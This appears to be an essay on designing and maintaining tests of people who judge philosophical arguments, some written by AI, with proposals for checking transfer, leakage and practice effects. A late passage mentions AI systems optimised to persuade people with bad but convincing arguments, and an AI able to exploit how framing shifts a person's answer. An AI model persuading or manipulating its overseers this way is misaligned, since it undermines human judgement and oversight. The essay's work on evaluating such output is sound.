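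In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) sees much of philosophy as deciding how to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and thinks there may be no single correct way to do this. For example, people who start from the same moral practices could extend them differently when deciding whether medical experiments on pigs are wrong. If he is right, a good record on checkable questions can't show that someone will reach the correct answer about the pigs, because there may not be one. It could still show that they will notice a bad argument on either side.

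These doubts are more damaging to plans for answering philosophical questions than to tests of people who judge arguments. Although Hume's thesis is still in dispute, the fault in Critique 1 is as easy to check as many planted flaws. Skill at finding local faults like this one probably carries over to open questions. There is much less reason to expect that skill at weighing intuitions, or at judging a new kind of argument, also carries over.

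### Testing whether the ranking holds

A tester can directly test whether scores carry over by ranking evaluators on settled questions, then asking the same people to judge arguments about open ones. She keeps these judgments sealed. As open questions are answered, she checks whether the highest-ranked evaluators were also right most often.

Topics that mix philosophy with mathematics are good sources of questions. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting theory. Which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, but a proof can settle whether a given set of properties is contradictory. Evaluators could judge an informal argument that the properties are compatible before anyone has worked out the proof. The tester could also include disputes in which specialists from opposing sides later agree, though such agreement is weaker evidence than a proof.

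She should decide in advance what result would count as transfer. Suppose the planted-flaw scores have a reliability of 0.70 and the judgments on open questions, which will be fewer, have a reliability of 0.40. Even if both depend on exactly the same ability, the expected correlation is only √(0.70 × 0.40), or 0.53. A correlation of 0.50 would therefore suggest almost complete transfer, and one of 0.20 would suggest that most of the skill didn't carry over. She should also control for general reasoning ability, which may help people do well on both sets of questions for reasons unrelated to philosophy.

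Before the first proof is available, the tester can check whether people who did well on ethics also do well on philosophy of mind, and whether people trained to find some kinds of flaw can find others. If people rank very differently on two familiar topics, their ranking is unlikely to hold on unfamiliar ones.

This test can't cover questions that are never settled. The questions people do settle are probably more tractable, so good results on them would make it more plausible that scores carry over to the rest, but wouldn't prove it.

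### Keeping the tests usable

Items stop measuring evaluators' ability once their answers leak, whether through evaluators' conversations or an AI's training data. The tester should keep the items private and replace about a quarter of them each year. Replacement would take about 130 expert hours a year. Reusing the rest lets her compare results from year to year. If new evaluators catch 85 per cent of the flaws in old items but only 65 per cent in new ones, and specialists find the two sets equally hard, the old items have probably leaked.

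People also get better at a test by taking it. Suppose a group's average d′ rises from 1.05 to 1.35 after a training course, while a similar group that took the same tests without the course rises from 1.05 to 1.25. The course explains only about 0.10 of the first group's 0.30 gain. Both groups should see new arguments the second time, because otherwise some people will remember the answers.

Evaluators whose jobs depend on their scores will train for the test. That is useful if they learn to read more carefully, but they may only learn a list of fallacies. To find out which, the tester can include one or two kinds of flaw in the test that are left out of all training materials and published examples. If evaluators get better at finding the published kinds but not the withheld ones, they have learned the list rather than how to read more carefully.

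Changes in AI writing are the hardest to keep up with. An evaluator who could find the flaws in one model's arguments may miss those in its successor's, especially if the newer model is more persuasive. Dai expects developers to optimise AI systems for persuasion, leaving people without a defence against bad but convincing philosophical arguments. Carlsmith describes an AI that can tell when a person's answer to a question would depend on how it asks. Scores should therefore be reported with the test date and the names of the models that wrote the items, and evaluators should take a short new test whenever the AI they review changes substantially.

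Some of the new items could be critiques that the best current AI judges disagree about or wrongly rate highly. Cooper and colleagues found difficult items in both ways. But choosing items this way will tend to make the test harder each year. If the same people still catch 70 per cent of the flaws in the old items but only 60 per cent in the new ones, the difference is most likely due to harder items rather than worse evaluators.
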